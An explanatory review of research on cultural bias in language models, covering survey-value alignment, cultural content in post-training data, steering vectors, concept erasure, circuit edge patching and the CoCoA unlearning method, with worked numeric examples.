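If training a model on a language also taught it the values of that language's speakers, models that are better at Danish should match Danes' values more closely. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with three Gemma models and three OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-4o. They asked each model to imagine surveying ten people on a topic, then compared the share of those people in favour with the share in the World Values Survey.

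Gemma models with better language skills matched the speakers' values more closely in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, this was true only in English, and in Dutch the better models matched less closely. These patterns are tentative because each family had only three models. Five of the six models leaned towards American values in Dutch and three did in Danish, but none did in Portuguese. Since Denmark and the Netherlands are Western countries, this is better evidence of a bias towards American values than of one towards Western values in general.

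How consistently a model answered predicted its match with the survey better than its language skills did. Part of this is simply statistical, because random variation weakens any correlation:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(model's consistency × survey's consistency)

If a model's underlying correlation with Danes were 0.8, but the model's consistency were 0.25 and the survey's 0.8, the observed correlation would be only about 0.36. The best models in the study reached about 0.4. A developer who added Danish text and saw the correlation rise would need to check that the model hadn't just become more consistent.

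### The Culture Funnel

Developers can also rebalance the data used after pretraining. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) at Cohere Labs argue that cultural content is lost at this stage. They used the model Command A to label 5.6 million samples from ten datasets by subject, task, place and whether they were cultural. The table shows the percentage labelled cultural in one dataset for each stage of training.

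| Stage and dataset | All samples | Humanities and arts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (CulturaX) | 65% | 88% | 18% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (Dolci, from Olmo 3) | 12% | 49% | 3% |
| Preference training (UltraFeedback) | 18% | 36% | 1% |
| Reasoning (OpenThoughts) | under 1% | 26% | under 1% |

The overall share is higher in the preference data than in the fine-tuning data, so it doesn't fall steadily. The four datasets also come from different projects, so the table doesn't show the training of any single model.

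The cultural share falls from 65% in the CulturaX sample to 12% in the Dolci sample, partly because mathematics makes up 42% of the Dolci sample and under 0.1% of the CulturaX one. If every subject in Dolci had the same cultural share as in CulturaX, about 35% of Dolci would be cultural, so the change of subjects explains roughly 30 points of the 53-point drop. The other 23 points come from lower shares within subjects. Some of that may be due to the method, because Command A read whole documents from CulturaX but only the prompts from Dolci, and a long document has more chances to mention something cultural. Sahu and colleagues also took 100,000 documents from English and 10,000 from each other language, so the 65% is not the share for CulturaX as a whole.

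"Cultural" is a broad label here that covers most translation requests, questions about stereotypes, and a math problem about the cost of a wedding in rupees. It also covers American culture, so a falling share of cultural samples doesn't mean the data is becoming more Western. India was the most common place in the cultural samples from both CulturaX and Dolci.

Three annotators per language labelled 100 prompts and often disagreed on the culture label. Their agreement ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Command A's agreement with the majority ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. The culture labels are probably reliable enough to distinguish 65% from 1%, but not 12% from 18%. Labels for place were much more reliable in most languages.

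Sahu and colleagues then used the labels in two experiments with small models. In the first, they further trained Tiny Aya Global, a finished multilingual model, on only the cultural part of a translated version of Dolci. In the second, they fine-tuned the base version of Tiny Aya on the entire translated dataset, with and without labels for culture, place, subject and task on the examples. The changes are in percentage points.

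| Test | Further training on cultural examples only | Keeping everything and adding labels |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms (NormAd) | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| Everyday cultural knowledge (BLEnD) | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Social stereotypes (BBQ) | 0.0 | +6.0 |
| Mathematics (MGSM) | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| General knowledge (Global MMLU) | −1.6 | +2.3 |

The first experiment was really a form of deletion, because it discarded the 85% of examples without the cultural label. It barely improved the model's results on norms and made its mathematics worse. The dataset consisted of about 50,000 English prompts translated into 66 languages, so the 474,800 cultural examples probably came from only about 7,000 different prompts. A large collection of original cultural text might have done better.

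Labels look much more promising, but the eight-point gain depends on how the model is tested. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the labels lowered its score on norms from 68.6% to 64.7%. The instructions to Command A also included sample questions from the norms and stereotypes tests, the two with the largest gains, so the labels may have suited those tests unusually well. Each result comes from a single run, and the six-point gain on stereotypes is not evidence that the model became less Western.

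### Is the knowledge missing, or just unused?

The subtitle of *The Culture Funnel*, "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data", is hard to dispute if taken literally, since no prompt can bring out a custom that a model has never read about. Several results suggest that missing knowledge is common. In *Fluent but Foreign*, telling the models to answer as an average Indian narrowed the gap between their knowledge of India and of the United States only from 16.1 to 14.4 points. *CultureScope* (2025), which covers Spanish and Chinese culture, finds that reasoning at length doesn't reliably make up for missing cultural knowledge. *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions written from local sources in 11 language groups, and found that letting models look up documents gave limited and uneven gains on obscure cultural facts.

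But models also fail to use knowledge they have, as the experiments with false statements about customs showed. The labelling experiment supports this too. Cohere's *The Culture Funnel* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that the labels only made the data's existing cultural content more explicit. The model gained eight points on norms without any new cultural text, so the relevant knowledge must already have been in its training data. Its score for everyday knowledge, which labels can't supply, fell slightly.

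Sarvam-M's writing suggestions show both problems. When its instructions stated that the user was Indian, all of its first suggestions became Indian foods, festivals and people, so it needed no new data to name them. But its descriptions were still generic, such as "spices that tell a story". More text by Indians about what they actually cook might make the descriptions more specific.

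## Can the bias be changed inside a trained model?

Changing the trained model may be enough when it has the right knowledge but doesn't use it, as with Sarvam-M. Researchers have tried adding a vector to the activations, removing a direction from them and changing the weights. Some of these methods make small models respond much better to cultural cues. But none of them supplies missing knowledge, and most need someone to specify the culture first.

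### Knowing the local answer but not giving it

If you ask GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answers "orange". If you ask what colour a pumpkin is in Japan, it answers "green", which is true of most Japanese pumpkins. The example comes from Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, who call this difference the explicit–implicit localisation gap. For Russian, it is

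gap = P(local answer | English question with "I live in Russia") − P(local answer | Russian question with no country)

They measured it with questions in Turkish, Russian, French, Bengali and English about names, cities and customs. Each question had two options, usually a local one and an American one. For example, a model had to pick Sergey or Bill as the user's more likely name.

The gap was usually over 10 percentage points. Larger models had smaller gaps. The gap was 37 points for Llama 3.1 8B but 20 for the 70B version, and 35 for Gemma 2 9B but 22 for the 27B version. The largest gap was 68 points, for Bengali questions to Aya 8B, a model built to be multilingual.

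Some of these questions have no right answer unless the prompt names a country, because someone who writes in French may live in Chicago or Kinshasa. When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o refused to answer 64% of the questions about cities, which is arguably the best response.

When the researchers supplied the missing context by putting a single word such as "baklava" or "Istanbul" in front of a question, the gap shrank sharply. A model may therefore respond badly to a user until they happen to mention a local dish.

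However, naming the country also made responses more alike. Veselovsky and colleagues had models respond 30 times to each of 24 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a bedtime story, and measured how similar the responses were. Naming the country raised the average similarity from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also judged the responses to be more stereotypical when the prompt named the country.

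### Adding a steering vector

A steering vector is meant to have the same effect as naming the country, without changing the prompt. To make one, researchers run a model on the same questions with and without a sentence such as "I live in Jordan", save the activations h at one layer, and subtract the averages:

v = (average h with the sentence) − (average h without it)

While the model writes its answer, they add a multiple of v at that layer:

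h′ = h + αv

If activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (2, 1) with the sentence and (5, 5) without it, then v would be (−3, −4). If a new question that names no country produces (6, 5), steering with α = 1 changes this to (3, 1), and α = 0.5 changes it to (4.5, 3). A negative α shifts the activations in the opposite direction.

Veselovsky and colleagues tried steering on Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. Activation patching had suggested that local context affects the answer mainly between layers 23 and 30, and steering worked best in roughly the same layers. Vectors computed from English prompts also worked on questions in other languages, and a vector computed only from questions about names helped on questions about other subjects.

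When every question has one American option, a vector could succeed just by making the model avoid American answers. The researchers therefore ran another test with five options per question, one from each country. The table gives the percentage of local answers; random guessing would score 20%.

| Country | Language of the prompt only | Steering added | Country named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
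| Bangladesh | 41.8 | 71.9 | 86.3 |
| Russia | 28.6 | 54.2 | 91.4 |
| Turkey | 28.5 | 52.6 | 84.1 |
| France | 23.3 | 30.8 | 86.0 |
| United States | 21.9 | 59.6 | 84.8 |

On average, steering closed about 43% of the gap between not naming a country and naming it, but only 12% for France. These figures may be somewhat optimistic because each is the best result from 35 combinations of layer and steering strength.

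When the prompt was in English and named no country, the model chose the American option 21.9% of the time, hardly more than it would by guessing. So this test doesn't show an American default, although other tests do.

The researchers also steered toward each country using the average of the other four countries' vectors. This raised the share of local answers from 28.8% to 44.1% on average. Part of each vector therefore seems to mean something like "answer for the place this language suggests" rather than "answer for Turkey".

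Steering towards a country sometimes produced answers from its neighbours. When Gemma was asked in English for a local recipe, the Turkish vector produced muhammara, which the model described as a Syrian dip, and the Russian vector produced Ukrainian borscht. When Gemma was asked for a traditional dance, the Bangladeshi vector produced Bharatanatyam, from Tamil Nadu in southern India. These are only a few examples, but they fit the evidence that models blend neighbouring cultures. If a model represents Bangladesh partly as India, a vector built from that representation will also steer partly towards India.

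For English prompts, steering reduced stereotyping compared with naming the country, but didn't prevent it. The stereotype scores were 0.403 when the prompt named the country, 0.156 with steering and 0.008 with neither. For French prompts, steering led to more stereotyping (0.267) than naming the country did (0.192). Steered responses were nearly as varied as ordinary ones. But all the stereotype scores come from GPT-4o, and Veselovsky and colleagues acknowledge that people from these cultures should judge the texts.

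### Steering with features

*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* makes its vectors from the features into which it breaks activations down. It runs about 200 statements on each of 22 countries through a model, keeps the features that best predict the country, and averages each feature's strength by country. For Egypt, say, the steering vector is

δ = (Egypt's average) − (average of the other 21)

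v = W_decᵀ δ

where W_dec is the matrix that converts features back into activations.

The same averages can be used to measure the cultural default. When prompts gave no cultural cue, 33.1% of responses were closest to the average for the United States and 26.9% to that for the United Kingdom. However, seven of the 22 entries are mainly English-speaking and only one, Egypt, is in Africa, so a response about Ghana would have had to count as a different entry.

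Two AI judges compared steered responses from Gemma 2 9B with responses to prompts that began "I am from" and the country. They rated the steered response more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and the prompted response more faithful in 24%. They also found that the steered response mentioned rarer things in 53% of comparisons, against 17% for the prompted response. This suggests that the model already had information about these rarer things but didn't include it when the prompt only named the country. The researchers had asked GPT-4.1 to write roughly half of the 200 statements and to include rarer concepts, which may have helped.

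These results seem to contradict the five-option test, in which naming the country worked far better than steering. But in Veselovsky and colleagues' open-ended test, GPT-4o also rated steered responses as more faithful than explicitly prompted ones in four of the five languages. Naming the country may work better for getting correct answers, while steering may produce more interesting stories.

Anyone can type "I live in Turkey" into a chatbot, but steering requires access to the model's activations, which companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't give their users. Steering towards a particular country also requires knowing which country the user wants, and a developer who knows that could add it to the prompt instead.

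### Erasing a direction

Concept erasure tries to make a property unreadable from the activations. The simplest version removes a single direction. Let u be a vector of length 1 that points along it. We want to subtract some multiple c of u from h, so that nothing is left in that direction:

u · (h − cu) = 0

Since u · u = 1, this gives c = u · h, and therefore

h′ = h − (u · h)u

Suppose the average activation is (5, 5) for American dinners and (2, 1) for Jordanian ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). For the American average, u · h = 3 + 4 = 7, and

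h′ = (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

For the Jordanian average, u · h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and

h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The two averages are now identical. This example uses only two numbers, so very little other information is left, but a real model has thousands of other directions.

Bolukbasi and colleagues used this method in 2016 to remove gender from word embeddings, an older technology that gave each word one fixed vector. They used pairs such as "he" and "she" to find a direction for gender, then removed it from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse".

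In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* showed that much of the gender bias remained after this treatment. They took 5,000 words that had leaned strongly male or female beforehand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It predicted the original lean of the other 4,000 with 89% accuracy, compared with 98% for the untreated vectors. "Nurse" no longer pointed towards "she", but it was still close to other stereotypically female words such as "receptionist". A Western default could survive in the same way. "Thanksgiving", "baseball" and "meatloaf" might still be close together even if someone removed one direction that separates America from Jordan.

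*Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes more than one direction. It trains a linear classifier to predict the property, removes the direction that the classifier uses, and repeats this with new classifiers until they do no better than guessing. On word embeddings, this reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49%, but a small neural network, which can detect more complicated patterns, was still 85% accurate. Each round also removes any other information stored in that direction.

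*LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure, achieves the same goal in one step. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear classifier can beat guessing if every group has the same average activation. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For two groups, the formula is

h′ = h − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

Here d is the difference between the two groups' averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in the activations vary together. The fraction measures how far h lies towards one group, taking those correlations into account. Its values at the two groups' averages differ by exactly 1, so subtracting the fraction times d makes the averages equal.

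LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. The layers of a language model aren't linear, so a later layer could still use information that LEACE has hidden from a linear probe. Erasing information that a probe can read may also have no effect on the model's answers. When Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove grammatical properties from a language model in 2021, a probe's accuracy in reading a property didn't predict how much the model relied on it.

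### Why "Western" is the wrong thing to erase

Most tests of these methods have concerned gender, race or grammar, so they don't show what would happen to a cultural default. The two-dimensional example suggests that erasure might even make the default worse. After the projection, both dinners are at (0.8, −0.6). If the later layers produce "meatloaf" at that point, the model will now name meatloaf for the Jordanian family too, even though the prompt says where they live.

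Users also ask about the West, and a model must distinguish between countries to tell them what Americans eat at Thanksgiving or how to address a letter to a British judge. The ideal model would ignore gender completely when answering many questions, such as whether an applicant is qualified for a job, but there are far fewer questions about food, festivals or family life where it would ignore the country.

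*Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) identifies features inside models that respond to particular cultures however a question is worded. Removing these features made the models worse at tasks that depend on culture, and steering along them changed the cultural knowledge in the output. Erasing them to reduce bias would therefore also remove information the models need for those tasks.

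### Disabling the connections behind a bias

If a bias depended on a few parts of a model, developers could disable those parts and leave the rest alone. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, looked for such parts in GPT-2 and Llama 2. They studied social stereotypes, for example in how a model completes "Afghan people are so", rather than the cultural default.

They examined *edges*, the connections that carry one component's output to another. To find out whether an edge matters, they ran the model on an altered prompt, such as "Emirati people are so", and used the result to replace the activation on that edge:

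effect = |bias with the edge replaced − original bias|

Testing every edge separately would take too long. *Edge attribution patching* estimates every edge's effect at once by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient, which measures how quickly the bias score changes as an activation changes.

Chandna and colleagues then replaced the activations on the most important edges (400 in the smaller GPT-2 and 3,000 in Llama 2) and tested the models on two unrelated tasks. The table gives the percentage changes.

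| Model and prompt | Bias | Judging grammar | Recognising names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, nationality | −35.9 | −22.6 | −20.4 |
| GPT-2 Large, nationality | +8.9 | −3.1 | −6.0 |
| Llama 2, nationality | −9.2 | −2.1 | −0.01 |
| Llama 2, nationality, after "As expected," | −35.4 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Llama 2, gender | −28.8 | −5.7 | −6.3 |

The paper concludes that reducing bias this way damages other abilities because the same edges serve both. This holds for GPT-2 Small, but in one Llama 2 test the bias fell by a third with almost no damage to other abilities.

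The bias figures are hard to interpret. For most of the study, the bias score was the total probability of positive words (or male words, for gender) among the ten most likely next words, so a model could also score lower because it had become worse at finishing sentences.

In GPT-2 Small and Llama 2, it took about 40% of the top-ranked edges to reduce the bias score by 90%. The important edges also changed with the wording. When "As expected," was added to the start of a sentence about a nationality, the important edges overlapped very little with those for the original sentence, so an intervention designed for one sentence might miss another with the same meaning.

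Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, repeated this kind of experiment on models' tendency to write more positively about "us" than about "them". They also disabled the same number of edges at random, a control that Chandna and colleagues lacked. In models up to Llama 3 8B, replacing the top-ranked edges reduced the bias more than replacing random ones, but it also substantially damaged the models' grammar judgements, common sense and ability to predict ordinary text. This is better evidence that a bias and general language ability can share connections.

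### Unlearning, and a goal that depends on the context

In its simplest form, unlearning trains a model to minimise

loss = (error on text to keep) − λ × (error on text to forget)

Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text, and λ sets how strong this effect is. Without the first term, training could reduce the loss by making the model bad at everything.

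*BiasUnlearn*, a 2025 method for reducing stereotypes, combines forgetting and retaining in this way. In *CoCoA*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) adapted it to cultural bias and compared it with their own method, also called CoCoA. They argue that methods designed for stereotypes have the wrong goal for cultural bias, because they try to make a model treat two groups equally in every context. In a sentence about "a representative Korean dessert drink", a model should favour *sikhye*, a sweet rice drink, over espresso.

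CoCoA gives the model a different goal for each kind of sentence. It scores each item by how much the sentence raises its probability:

score = log P(item | sentence) − log P(item)

gap = score of the local item − score of the Western item

When the sentence contains a cultural cue, the loss is

loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^−gap)]

This is 0.05 if the local item leads by 3, 0.69 if the two are tied and 3.05 if the Western item leads by 3. When there is no cue, the loss is

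loss = 2 × (gap / 10)² + ((gap − original gap) / 10)²

The first term pulls the two items towards a tie, and the second discourages large changes. Together they are lowest when the gap is a third of its original size. Each training step uses the same two items in both kinds of sentence, so the model can't succeed by always preferring sikhye or always avoiding espresso. (Lee and colleagues trained a small add-on and left the original weights fixed.)

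They used the tests that Naous and colleagues built for Arabic and Asian languages, with different sentences and items for training and evaluation. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the Western item scored higher, averaged over ten language settings. The targets are 0% with a cue and 50% without one.

| Model | Original: cue | Original: no cue | BiasUnlearn: cue | BiasUnlearn: no cue | CoCoA: cue | CoCoA: no cue |
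|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 43 | 39 | 47 | 15 | 50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42 | 46 | 42 | 47 | 25 | 51 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47 | 47 | 47 | 47 | 35 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 47 | 49 | 47 | 49 | 21 | 52 |

CoCoA reduced the bias in sentences with a cue from 43% to 24% on average, while BiasUnlearn left it at about 44%. The comparison is a little unfair because BiasUnlearn trained only on sentences without a cue. The result is therefore better evidence that the training goal matters than that unlearning can't work.

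Methods with a single goal can overcorrect. In Korean, BiasEdit, another adapted method, made Llama prefer Korean items whether or not there was a cue. Llama's score fell from 47% to 21% with a cue and from 49% to 22% without one.

Telling the models to answer as a person with the relevant cultural background hardly helped. Llama's score for sentences with a cue went from 36.4% to 36.2%. Naming the country had a large effect in Veselovsky and colleagues' tests, but the sentences here already contained a cue, so the instruction added little.

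With CoCoA, Llama lost at most 0.4 percentage points on five general tests. Llama's stereotype scores also barely changed (from 65.8% to 65.3% on CrowS-Pairs), which supports treating stereotypes and cultural bias as separate problems.

### What CoCoA did not change

CoCoA worked almost entirely by suppressing Western items. In sentences with a cue, the average Western item became about a thousand times less likely, while the local item became only about 23% more likely. The model learned not to put espresso in a sentence about Korean drinks, but probably gained no new information about sikhye. All the wrong answers in these tests were Western, so the results don't show whether the model would still confuse a Korean drink with a Chinese one.

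The scores for sentences without a cue come closest to measuring the cultural default, but a model can score 50% and still be more likely to write the Western option. Suppose a sentence doubles the probability of "lasagna" from 2% to 4%, and of "kabsa" from 0.1% to 0.2%. The two dishes get the same score because the formula adjusts for their usual probabilities, but the model is still 20 times as likely to write "lasagna".

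The 50% target is also debatable. In Vietnamese sentences without a cue, Llama originally favoured the Western item in only 20% of comparisons. CoCoA raised this to 36%, which counts as an improvement because it is closer to 50%. But a person who writes in Vietnamese and mentions no other country might well expect Vietnamese food. Lee and colleagues tested CoCoA only on sentences with a gap to fill, so its effect on a story about a family dinner, for example, is unknown.

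### Other languages and later training

A fix that works in one language may need adjusting for another. The settings that suited most of Lee and colleagues' languages left Llama favouring Western items in 69% of the Korean sentences that had no cue. They had to make the penalty for changing the original gap 20 times as strong to bring this down to 51%. In sentences with a cue, CoCoA reduced Llama's Western preference by an average of 31.8 points in Korean, Japanese and Chinese, but by only 17.1 points in five South Asian languages, even though the bias was about equally strong in both groups beforehand.

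Lee and colleagues trained a separate add-on for each language, so a chatbot would have to choose the right one for each conversation. A single add-on for all ten languages did nearly as well when there was a cue (17% compared with 15%), but it overshot when there wasn't, at 56%. *CuMA* (2026), which studies values rather than foods or names, attributes a similar problem to interference between training signals from different cultures, which pulls the model towards an average. It trains several add-ons and selects among them using information about the user's background. It isn't obvious how either approach would work for a Kenyan who writes in English and gives no other information.

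Later training can also undo a fix or leave it acting on the wrong part of the model. Chandna and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Shakespeare, which had nothing to do with nationality. The edges that produced the bias changed even though the bias itself didn't, so a developer who kept disabling the old edges could have damaged the model without reducing its bias. Prama and colleagues saw similar changes after fine-tuning on Shakespeare and after training meant to reduce the bias.

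Researchers calculate steering vectors and erasure formulas from the activations of one version of a model, so someone has to recalculate and retest them after an update. The recalculation takes little computing. Further training tends to undo unlearning much sooner than it undoes the filtering of pretraining data, as O'Brien and colleagues found with knowledge of dangerous biology.

It is unknown whether CoCoA's effects last. Three of the four models that Lee and colleagues used were base models, and the researchers did not post-train them afterwards. Supervised fine-tuning can greatly change which countries a model names, so it might undo a fix applied earlier.
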